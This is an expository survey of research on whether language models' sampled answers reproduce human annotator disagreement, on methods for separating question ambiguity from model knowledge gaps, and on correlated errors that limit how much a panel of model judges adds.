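For many tasks, the obvious way to find the true distribution of answers is to ask a group of people. One reader may label a sarcastic comment as amusement, another as annoyance, and a third as neutral. The language researcher Barbara Plank named this *human label variation* in 2022 and argued that it reflects real differences in interpretation rather than mistakes. If a model's samples varied in the same way, a researcher could draw ten samples instead of hiring ten people.

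There is no strong reason to expect a model's samples to disagree about a text in the way people do, since random sampling alone can make them differ. A model trained on the writing of millions of people might still have learned how they would divide over the text, but experiments are needed to show whether its own answers divide the same way.

A model can "vary in the same way" as human annotators in two senses, which Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) measure separately in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* The first is predicting which texts people will disagree about. If a share p of people choose a yes-or-no label, their disagreement is the variance p(1 − p), and the test is whether the model's variance is high on the texts where human variance is high. The second is matching the proportions, which they measure by the average gap between the model's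 share and the human share.

A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. If 20% of people call a post hateful and a model estimates 80%, it gets the amount of disagreement exactly right but the majority view wrong. Now suppose the human shares on two posts are 33% and 40%. A model that estimates 40% and 33% is off by only seven points on each post but ranks the wrong one as more divisive. A model that estimates 15% and 40% has a larger average error but ranks the posts correctly.

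Neither ability is the same as calibration. Suppose that 60% of people choose a label and a model picks that label with complete confidence. The model is right and its confidence is justified if the goal is to name the majority's choice, but its answer leaves out 40% of people if the goal is to describe what they think.

### Forty samples against a handful of readers

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared model samples directly with human labels in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*. They took 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people had each labelled with one or more of 28 categories, such as gratitude, annoyance or neutral. Four models labelled each comment 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures. The researchers warn that temperature sampling and human disagreement are different, and they use the samples only to estimate each model's answer distribution.

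The entropy of a model's labels had a rank correlation of 0.20 to 0.24 with the entropy of the human labels. The models' answers varied slightly more on the comments that divided people, but the difference was far too small to rely on. Some of the shortfall is due to the human labels, since three to five people give a very rough estimate of entropy. But this doesn't explain most of it, because an older and much smaller model trained on the human labels reached 0.47 on the same comments.

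The proportions didn't match well either. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the distance from the human labels was 0.45 to 0.59 for the four models and 0.30 for the trained one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 brought every model closer to the human labels, but only by 0.02 to 0.09. More randomness can't close most of the gap, because much of the gap doesn't come from disagreement among people. Even on comments where all the people chose the same emotion, the four models were 0.31 to 0.56 away. Three of them, for example, used the label "disapproval" far too often, which no temperature setting corrects.

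The correlation between the human and model shares varied by emotion. It was 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude, which people usually express in obvious words, and 0.10 to 0.15 for approval, which often depends on context.

### Asking for the proportions instead

A model's direct estimate of how people would answer may reflect their disagreement better than repeated samples of its own answer. Ni and colleagues compared the two methods on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They either asked the model what proportion of people would choose a label, or sampled its answer ten times and used the share of samples with that label. In 120 comparisons, the stated proportion was better at identifying divisive texts 95% of the time. On texts that had split people strongly, it was closer to the real proportions 98% of the time.

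This comparison is a little unfair to sampling. Under the sampling prompt, models had to give the label that people would most likely choose. A model that correctly predicts a 60 to 40 split should give the majority label every time, so its samples will show no disagreement. Spread under this prompt measures uncertainty about which label is in the majority, not the size of the split. As expected, sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label. Inoshita and colleagues asked their models for the emotion itself, so their results are better evidence about ordinary samples.

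Ni and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helps. They compared models trained to reason by rewards for checkable answers, as in mathematics, with assistants built on the same base models and trained on human preferences. On texts that split people strongly, the reasoning models came closer than the assistants to the human proportions in only 18% of 50 comparisons. On a random selection of texts, where people mostly agreed, they came closer in 62%. Asking the assistants to reason step by step improved their estimates in 70% of comparisons on the divisive texts, so reasoning itself probably doesn't explain the reasoning models' poor results there. Training that rewards a single correct answer is a more likely explanation. When the researchers read 40 cases where a reasoning model and an assistant differed, the reasoning model had usually assumed that everyone would apply the labelling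 guidelines the same way.

None of the models was good at this in absolute terms. On the divisive texts, the human share was always between one third and two thirds, so predicting 50% every time would be off by at most 17 percentage points. The models' average errors were between 19 and 29 points for every task and prompting method. The models had no information that the researchers had picked these texts for being divisive, but much of the task is detecting divisive texts.

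Training on human labels helps in some cases. On hate speech, a small model trained on thousands of labels had a correlation of 0.55 with the variance in human labels, compared with 0.46 for the best large model asked for proportions. On preferences between chatbot answers, the small model's correlation was 0.02, compared with 0.23 for the best large model.

### Thirteen models and three readers

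The most encouraging evidence comes from a simpler task. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text presents climate change as a security threat. The three researchers and 13 language models independently labelled 100 texts from each study, following the same written rules. All but the oldest model agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other.

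To see whether the same texts were difficult for people and models, the researchers set one person aside at a time. They called a text clear if the other two people agreed on it and ambiguous if they didn't. In the seven studies where people agreed more, the models' average agreement with the person set aside was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. In the other seven, it was about 0.81 on clear texts and 0.65 on ambiguous ones.

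The figure of 0.66 means that the models sided with the majority on about two thirds of the texts that split people two to one. This is because, with three people and two possible labels, whenever the other two disagree, the person set aside must agree with one of them and so belongs to the majority. A fourth person would side with the majority as often as the models did if two thirds of people shared the majority's reading. On these texts, it would be a mistake to count every departure from a human label as a model error, since one of the three people also disagreed with the majority.

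The models also disagreed with each other more often on texts that divided people. In the seven studies with better human agreement, two randomly chosen models gave different labels about 8% of the time when the people were unanimous and 25% when they were split. The other studies showed nearly the same increase. Nakamura and colleagues then recruited 165 online workers to label 20 texts per study, ten on which the models had agreed most and ten on which they had agreed least. The workers disagreed more on the second group, so the models' disagreement also predicted disagreement among people who had played no part in the first comparison.

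Some of this agreement may arise because GPT-5.5 helped write the labelling rules, which could have made them easier for language models to follow. The main findings still held for three studies with their original rules. Clearer rules for one study raised agreement among the three people from 0.27 to 0.64 (0 is chance), so part of their disagreement came from the rules rather than the texts.

These results support only the first of the two abilities that Ni and colleagues distinguish. Three people can split only two to one, so the study can show that models disagree with each other on the same texts that people disagree on, but not whether a text that divides the models 9 to 4 would divide the public in that ratio. Most of its evidence also comes from comparing different models, which may each have consistent tendencies, as human annotators do. Nakamura and colleagues found that repeated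 runs of a single model can also identify ambiguous texts, but less reliably.

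## Tests that trace a disagreement to its source

When a model's answers split evenly between two options, the question may have two readings, or the model may lack the knowledge to answer it. Tomov and colleagues proved that no score computed from the answer distribution can distinguish these cases. An experiment can distinguish them by adding information. The experimenter changes one possible source of the disagreement, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the disagreement changes too.

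### Clarifying the question

Canada had two prime ministers in 1920, Robert Borden until July and Arthur Meighen after that. Suppose a model is asked "Who was prime minister of Canada in 1920?" and answers Borden in half its samples and Meighen in the other half, which is an entropy of 0.69 nats. The experimenter then asks the same model, at the same temperature, who was prime minister on 1 January 1920 and who was prime minister on 31 December 1920. The table shows three possible results, all consistent with the even split on the original question.

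| Chance of "Borden" for January | Chance of "Borden" for December | Entropy that remains (nats) | Entropy due to interpretation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |

In the first row, the model has learned who held office when, so the whole 0.69 nats comes from interpretation. In the last row, fixing the date makes no difference, so the split comes from a knowledge gap. In the middle row, both contribute.

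Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, turned this into a general method. With C for the clarification and Y for the answer, they use the identity

H(Y) = I(Y; C) + H(Y | C)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the answers pooled over all the clarified questions, and H(Y | C) is the average entropy of the answers within each one. The difference, I(Y; C), is the *mutual information*, or how much knowing the clarification reduces uncertainty about the answer. The arithmetic is the same as for splitting variance between and within models, with clarifications in place of models.

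The pooled answers can differ from the answers to the original question. A model that always takes "in 1920" to mean January will answer Borden every time, yet the clarified questions still give a mutual information of 0.69 nats. The method can find ambiguity that doesn't appear in the model's answers to the original question, but explaining an observed disagreement should also include checking that the pooled answers resemble the original ones.

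Hou and colleagues tested whether mutual information could pick out the ambiguous questions among 200 from AmbigQA, with GPT-3.5 answering the clarified questions. When GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy and 0.550 for asking the model how ambiguous the question was. With the dataset's own human-written clarifications, its AUROC rose to 0.898.

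The weak point is therefore the list of clarifications. Many ambiguities in AmbigQA become clear only when someone looks up the subject, and a model can't clarify a distinction it hasn't detected. On a second set of tasks, whose instructions were more obviously ambiguous, model-written clarifications scored 0.813.

Small batches also inflate the mutual information, because it is one estimated entropy minus another. With five clarifications, ten samples for each and three possible answers, chance adds about 0.08 nats even if clarifying the question has no effect on the answers.

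### What counts as a clarification

A list of clarifications can distort the result even when every item on it is sensible. If nine out of ten clarified questions ask about dates before July, a perfectly informed model gives a mutual information of 0.33 nats instead of 0.69. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, set three requirements that rule out such problems:

- *Uniqueness*: a clarified question has exactly one right answer. "Who was prime minister of Canada in the summer of 1920?" fails, because the office changed hands that summer.
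- *Faithfulness*: that answer is also a right answer to the original question. Asking who led Britain in January 1920 fails.
- *Answer equivalence*: clarifications with the same answer count as one, so January and March are a single reading.

Tang and colleagues also distinguish a question's ambiguity from the part of that ambiguity a particular model can act on. "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two right answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model that knows only one of the films does not have both answers to choose between.

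To find the answers a model can give, Tang and colleagues have it list all plausible answers, write a clarified question for each, and answer that question several times. They keep an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. This check removed many invalid answers and few valid ones, and the method recovered the reference answers best in seven of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't catch a false answer that the model consistently gives.

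Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue against using the model's answers at all to detect ambiguity. They prove that if each reading has one certain answer, and no two readings share an answer, the mutual information equals the entropy of the readings. The first row of the table meets these conditions, so its answers add nothing to a list of the readings.

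When the conditions fail, the answers can be misleading. If a model has information only about Borden, it gives his name for both dates, so the mutual information is zero although the question is ambiguous. A model that is sensitive to irrelevant wording may answer two equivalent clarifications differently, which makes the mutual information positive even when the question is unambiguous.

Their experiments confirm that the score depends partly on what the model knows. When they kept the clarifications for AmbigQA fixed and changed only the model that answered them, smaller models lowered the AUROC by up to 0.042. Their own method groups the clarifications by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, weighted by how plausible each reading is. Its AUROC averaged 0.633 over three datasets, compared with 0.609 for the best method that uses answers, and it needed far fewer tokens. On AmbigQA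 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, the method of Hou and colleagues scored slightly higher, at 0.720 versus 0.715.

A list of readings is enough to decide whether to ask users what they meant. Explaining why a model's answers disagree also requires looking at the answers, because only they show whether the choice of reading affects that model's output.

### Reading the reasons

Sampled answers often come with explanations, which may already show where the disagreement lies. The Canada question comes from *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* by Nan, He and colleagues (2025). Some of the answers they collected gave Meighen, with the explanation that he took office in July, while others gave Borden, with the explanation that he served until July. Both explanations can be true, so the answers differ only in their interpretation of "in 1920".

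In another of their examples, a model gave ten answers about the energy changes in a battery-powered flashlight. Five started with electrical energy in the battery and five with chemical energy. These statements contradict each other and only the second is right, so the split comes from a knowledge gap.

Nan and colleagues automated this reading. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept the questions whose answers had high entropy. A second model, OpenAI's o1-mini, read the ten answers and judged whether they disagreed because of ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. The prompt attributed the answers to a person called Tom. The researchers checked the model's judgments by clarifying each question and measuring how far the entropy fell.

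| Dataset and model | Fall when the verdict was ambiguity | Fall when it was both | Fall when it was missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B | 37% | 28% | 24% |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 42% | 32% | 30% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama 3 8B | 67% | 54% | 52% |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 | 28% | 24% | 24% |

The entropy fell most for "ambiguity" in every row, as expected, but the differences are modest. It also fell by between a quarter and a half on questions where the model lacks the fact, although clarifying those questions should do little. Nan and colleagues suggest that the extra detail helps the model understand the question.

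Some of the fall probably isn't due to clarification. The researchers selected questions whose ten samples had high entropy, and some of those batches must have been unusually varied by chance. A second batch would then tend to vary less even if the question were unchanged. Resampling the original questions would show how large this effect is. Nan and colleagues concede that the check also can't show how many individual verdicts are right, because nobody knows the true causes.

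The second model also named the missing fact or concept. For a set of hard physics questions, the researchers searched the web for the named concept and put a short passage about it before the question. On the questions each model had been unsure about, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30% to 72%, but Llama 3 8B's rose only from 28% to 35%. A passage found without the diagnosis might have helped as much, so the improvement is better evidence that knowledge was missing than that the second model had identified it correctly. Of 40 physics and chemistry answers the researchers checked by hand, 23 were still wrong after the passage was added, mostly because of faulty logic or calculation, so a knowledge gap can be a missing skill that a passage of facts doesn't supply.

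### Showing the model an earlier answer

An experimenter can also ask the same question again with one of the model's own answers added to the prompt, as in "One answer to this question is metformin". Nahum and colleagues call this iterative prompting and credit it to Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024).

If the model has learned the full range of right answers, the added answer gives it no new information. A model that has learned the common drugs for type 2 diabetes should give them in the same proportions after "metformin" is added as before. But if a model has not learned which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, it should treat the added answer as evidence and give it more often.

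Mutual information can measure this shift as well, now between the shown answer A and the next answer B:

I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that the prompt shows a and the model then answers b. If the two answers are independent, P(a, b) equals P(a) P(b), so every logarithm is zero and so is the score. If a model splits evenly between two answers but 90% of the time repeats whichever one the prompt shows, the score is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats.

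A positive score points to a knowledge gap only if the model uses the shown answer sensibly. The model may instead repeat whatever the prompt contains, or avoid repeating it. Suppose a model knows that a fire needs heat, fuel and oxygen, and always picks at random one of the two that the prompt did not mention. Its score is ln 3 − ln 2, or 0.41 nats, although it has no knowledge gap. Checking whether showing an answer makes the model more or less likely to give it would catch this case, but not copying. The score also can't exceed the entropy of the answers, so it is zero when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

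In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether copying tracks missing knowledge, using single tokens instead of whole answers. A text can have one right continuation, like "Vänern is the largest lake in", or many, like "Vänern is". They gave a model a text followed by one of the model's own likely continuations, then a document separator, then the text alone. They repeated this with several continuations and recorded the lowest entropy of the next token. A low value suggested that the model had adopted a continuation it had seen.

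To decide which uncertainty came from missing knowledge, the researchers used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If the larger model was nearly certain of the next token, they counted the smaller model's uncertainty as a knowledge gap. For Meta's LLaMA 7B, the copying test identified these cases with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's original entropy. The test failed on another model family, Pythia, scoring at most 0.54. The result also depended on the marker between the two texts. In one comparison, removing the marker reduced the AUROC for LLaMA from 0.68 to 0.56. A test of knowledge should not depend so much on formatting, so this one probably measures suggestibility in part.

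A simple classifier trained on LLaMA 7B's internal states did much better on the same kind of task, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94. The model therefore has more information about the source of its uncertainty than its copying shows. Ahdritz and colleagues also trained a small model on artificial questions, some with fixed answers and others with answers that changed randomly each time. It learned to copy a shown answer only when the question had a fixed one, so training can teach a model when to rely on a shown answer.

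### Training on pairs of answers

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) build such a test into training. For each question, they collect two independent answers from the source the model should imitate, such as two people labelling the same image. The model learns to predict the first answer from the question alone, and the second from the question and the first answer. They compare this to letting a student peek at another's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it. The training loss penalises both too much and too little copying, so a well-trained model should copy the first answer only as far as it helps predict the second.

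*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses X-rays to explain why one answer per question is not enough. Suppose a model can't distinguish between the scans in a large group, and gives each a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Every scan might be borderline, so that doctors would split evenly on each, or half the scans might clearly call for a cast and the other half clearly not. With one doctor's opinion per scan, half the opinions are "yes" in both cases. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors disagree on half the scans in the first case and on none in the second.

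The second answer in each training pair has to be a real one. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that if the training data contain only one answer per question, even a model that predicts pairs can estimate only its total uncertainty, not how much of it comes from missing knowledge.

Johnson and colleagues turn the amount of copying into an estimate of error. Let p(y) be the probability the model gives y as the first answer, and p(y | y) the probability it gives y as the second answer when the first was also y. If the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, the expected squared gap between p(y) and the true probability is

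V(y) = p(y) [p(y | y) − p(y)]

For the borderline scans, p(yes | yes) is still 0.5, so V is zero and 50% is the true probability for each scan. For the clear scans, p(yes | yes) is 1, so V is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The square root of V is 0.5, which matches the gap between the 50% prediction and the true probability of 0 or 1 for each of these scans.

The researchers tested the estimate on photographs that more than 50 people each had labelled, so the true proportions were known fairly well. Their best pair-trained network estimated its squared error at 0.054, and the measured error was 0.052. They also trained eight networks separately and used the disagreement between them as an estimate, which came to 0.014 when the measured error was 0.053. When they made the task harder by scrambling part of each image and adding extra classes, the pair-trained network's estimate rose to 0.153 and its measured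 error to 0.150. The eight networks' estimate stayed at 0.014 while their error rose to 0.148.

For text, the ratio p(y) / p(y | y) can serve as a confidence score. A true statement can have a low probability just because there are many ways to word it, and dividing by p(y | y) corrects for this. If the model is calibrated on pairs, the chance that its source would never have given an answer is, on average, at most one minus this ratio. In one test, a small model trained on true statements about the digits of pi was asked about the 2,506th digit, which it had not learned. "That's the number six" had a ratio of 0.29, and the vaguer "That's an even number" had 0.53.

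On 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually within the limit, and filtering by the ratio removed them more effectively than filtering by token probabilities or by groups of answers with the same meaning. Some ratios were above 1, which a calibrated model would never produce, and a few malformed answers had ratios of about 10,000 or more. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the model is calibrated on pairs of whole texts, and good calibration of this kind is hard to achieve.

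Two answers per question reveal only the average and the variance of the true probabilities. For example, a model might face two groups of questions that it can't tell apart. In the first, the true probability of "yes" is 0.8 for half the questions and 0.2 for the rest. In the second, it is 0.5 for 64% of the questions, 0 for 18% and 1 for 18%. Both groups have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.09, so pairs of answers have the same distribution in each. But the average entropy of the true answers is 0.50 nats in the first group and 0.44 in the second. Four answers per question would distinguish the groups, because all four are "yes" 20.6% of the time in the first and 22.0% in the second.

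Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues extend the method to any number of answers per question. They call a model *higher-order calibrated* if it correctly predicts how the true probabilities are distributed within every group of questions it treats alike. They prove that such a model's estimate of ambiguity is right on average over the group. With k answers per question, a model can approximate higher-order calibration with an error proportional to 1/√k.

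These guarantees depend on data that may be expensive or impossible to collect. Several doctors can read one X-ray, but whether a patient recovers can be observed only once. Repeated samples from the model can't replace this data, because they come from the distribution whose accuracy is in doubt. A larger model can generate as many answers as needed, but the result then measures the distance to that model instead of to the truth.

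### Asking the model why it is uncertain

The simplest approach is to ask the model why it is uncertain. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on UA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 3,500 questions. After reasoning about a question, each model had to give an answer or choose one of two labels. "Data Uncertain" was for questions that were ambiguous or lacked information, and "Model Uncertain" was for clear questions beyond the model's ability. "Model Uncertain" was correct if the question had a known answer that the model failed to give, so it could be correct for one model and wrong for another.

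They scored each label with F1, which combines how often a model is right when it uses the label with the share of relevant cases it catches. The table gives some of the scores, out of 100. The last row is a calculated baseline for a program that always chooses "Data Uncertain".

| Model | Type of question | F1 for "Data Uncertain" | F1 for "Model Uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Knowledge | 69.8 | 4.0 |
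| Gemini 3 Flash | Knowledge | 72.0 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, standard version | Reasoning | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | Reasoning | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Always "Data Uncertain" | Either | 66.7 | 0.0 |

Several of these scores are barely above the baseline, although Ren and colleagues describe the models as reasonably good at the first label. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B, which reasons at length before it answers, solved 80% of the answerable reasoning problems but scored almost the same as a program that always attributes the failure to the question. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning leads a model to treat every problem as solvable, so that it attributes its own failure to a fault in the question. GPT-5 mini also reasons at length but scored 89.5 for "Model Uncertain" on the same problems, so this effect is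 not inevitable.

Some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable, because 1,000 of the knowledge questions come from a dataset that normally supplies background passages, and the models did not receive them. A few of these questions may be unclear without the passages, which would make "Data Uncertain" a fair response.

The skill seems to be trainable. Ren and colleagues rewarded two small Qwen models for choosing the right label on rewritten mathematics problems. The models then chose better labels on other subjects too, without losing accuracy.

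### Varying the wording, the weights and the random numbers

Taparia and colleagues apply the principle of changing one thing at a time to three possible sources. They measure each by the semantic entropy of five answers:

- For *input ambiguity*, they reword the question five times and take one greedy answer to each version.
- For *knowledge gaps*, they make five versions of the model by giving it a little extra training with different random seeds, and take one greedy answer from each.
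- For *decoding randomness*, they keep the question and the model fixed and sample five answers.

The table shows how well each score predicted wrong answers, measured by AUROC.

| Questions and model | Input ambiguity | Knowledge gaps | Decoding randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
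| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

The GSM8K rows are hard to interpret because the researchers counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference, which is a poor test for arithmetic. On TriviaQA, two of the scores, input ambiguity and decoding randomness, help predict errors, especially together. The error rate was 17% when both were low and 83% when both were high.

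The three scores are less useful as diagnoses. Missing knowledge should be a main cause of errors on trivia, yet the score for knowledge gaps did no better than guessing. The five versions of each model share nearly everything they learned, so they probably share the same gaps too. Separately trained models would be a stronger test. Taparia and colleagues also warn that the three scores do not add up to a total, because an ambiguous question can also widen the spread of sampled answers.

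The input ambiguity score has a deeper problem, because a reworded question keeps whatever ambiguity the original had. If answers change with the wording, the model is sensitive to irrelevant details, which can also happen because it lacks knowledge. One example in the paper is the question of which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the United States on 10 December 1993. The question gives an exact date and has no obvious second reading, yet its input ambiguity score is 0.72. Conversely, every rewording of the Canada question still allows both readings, so a model that always answers Borden would get a score of zero.

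## Disagreement between different models and between agents with different evidence

Versions of a model that differ only in a little extra training, like the five that Taparia and colleagues compared, probably share the same knowledge gaps. Models from different companies should share fewer, because they learned from different selections of text and went through different post-training. In tests by Tan, Sun and colleagues, a Llama model repeated few of a Qwen model's unanimous errors. A second model can therefore expose mistakes that no number of samples from the first would reveal, if it doesn't make them too.

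### A score for disagreement between models

Hamidieh and colleagues turned this idea into a score. They sample answers from the model under test and from several others, and rate how similar the answers in each pair are. The model's *self-similarity* is the average over pairs of its own answers. Its *cross-similarity* is the average over pairs that combine one of its answers with one from another model. The score has two parts, which add up to a total:

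own variation = 1 − self-similarity

cross-model disagreement = self-similarity − cross-similarity

total = 1 − cross-similarity

Suppose two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A model that gives the same answer in every sample has no variation between samples, even if the answer is wrong. If it is wrong and the other models never give it, the cross-model disagreement is 1, the highest possible value. If it is right and the other models give it 80% of the time, the disagreement is 0.2.

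The disagreement can also be negative. In the running example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, self-similarity is 0.46. If the other models always give the first answer, cross-similarity is 0.6 and the disagreement is −0.14. Adding this to the 0.54 from the model's own variation gives a total of 0.40, so the other models' consistency lowers the estimated uncertainty for this one. Self-similarity cancels out of the total, which depends only on how far the model's answers are from the other models' answers.

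The main experiment tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, on ten tasks, including question answering, mathematics, translation and summarisation. To keep the number of samples equal, the total was calculated from two answers from each of the five models, and the model's own variation from ten answers from that model alone.

On average over the five models, the total had a higher AUROC than own variation on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), 0.14 on conversational questions about a passage, and 0.13 on translation from German. On a set of short factual questions, the total raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

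Comparing answers with other models helped identify wrong answers most when the tested model's own samples nearly all agreed. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation between samples, cross-model disagreement was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This difference shrank as the variation between samples grew. Some earlier methods queried a second model only when the first model's samples disagreed, so they skipped the questions where a second model was most useful.

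Cross-model disagreement supplements the variation among a model's own answers but does not replace it. When Hamidieh and colleagues used each score to decide which answers to reject, disagreement alone did worse than a model's own variation on seven of the ten tasks, while their total did best on all ten. Disagreement was most informative on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. It was least informative on summaries, because different models can write different good summaries of one article. Tomov and colleagues' proof about ambiguous questions applies to several models as well as to one.

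The gain was also small on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several valid answers. Shared errors could explain it equally well, since models trained on the same text may all repeat the misconceptions that TruthfulQA covers.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

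Two models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors than other pairs. But accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when their companies and architectures differed. If this pattern continues, a second model's answer will become less independent of the first's as models improve, though the models will also make fewer errors.

Random picking underestimates how often independent models would choose the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If the three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of mistaken answers, two models that err independently would choose the same one 54% of the time when both are wrong. So the 60% may be due more to the questions than to any flaw the models share. Whatever the cause, agreement on a wrong answer misleads anyone who relies on it.

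Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. This falls to 91% if their errors have a correlation of 0.44 and they choose the same wrong option in 60% of their joint failures. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are independent, and 1 means that they always fail on the same questions.

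In November 2026, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separated the effect of correlation from that of accuracy. They had 15 open models judge whether simple claims were true, and measured how often both models in a pair accepted a false one. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, this rate of false agreement is

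p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each err 20% of the time, the probability that both err on the same question is 4% when their errors are independent, 8.2% when the errors have a correlation of 0.26, and 9.8% when the correlation is 0.36. Replacing the second model with one that errs 10% of the time, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces the probability from 9.8% to 6.3%. In this example, halving the second model's error rate therefore helps more than lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26.

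Pairing models from different families does little to prevent false agreement. With one type of classifier that reads a model's verdict from its internal states, using different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to count some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. In their illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true claim. An observer without the answers can identify only those six as shared errors, because the other four look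 exactly like agreement on the truth. Models that never contradict themselves would therefore pass this test however often they were wrong.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Correlated errors also limit what a larger panel can add. If N models' errors vary equally and have an average correlation of r, the variance of their average error is (1 + (N − 1)r)/N times that of a single model. Independent errors would make it 1/N. The panel is therefore worth as many independent votes as

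N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

As N grows, this approaches 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.44 no panel is worth more than 2.3 votes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. On RewardBench, the models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. In the other three tasks in the table, they judged how sentences relate to each other, such as whether one follows from another, and each item has labels from 100 people. The last column shows how accurate the vote would have been if the judges' errors had been independent.

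| Task | Error correlation | Effective votes | Vote of nine | Best single judge | Vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on only about one unanimous item in 5,000.

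Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common human label, and people disagree on many of the items. Nine models that shared a minority reading would all count as wrong. But this can't be the main explanation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and the correlation was highest on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

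Errors also correlate when some questions are harder for every model. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. The average correlation on MNLI fell from 0.39 to 0.06, which suggests that difficulty explains little of it. But human disagreement may not reflect how hard an item is for a model, so difficulty could account for more of the correlation than the test suggests.

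The invented model in the section on informative disagreement answers two-thirds of yes-or-no questions the same way every time and splits evenly on the rest. The errors of any two samples from it have a correlation of 0.48, so even a large number of samples is worth only about two independent votes. On RewardBench, nine models from seven companies were hardly more independent than samples from this one model.

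A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 model judges to check product descriptions. The judges had an average correlation of 0.36, which gave the panel about 2.6 effective votes, yet it was more accurate than any of its members. The formula describes how much the average error varies, but the result of a vote also depends on how accurate the members are.

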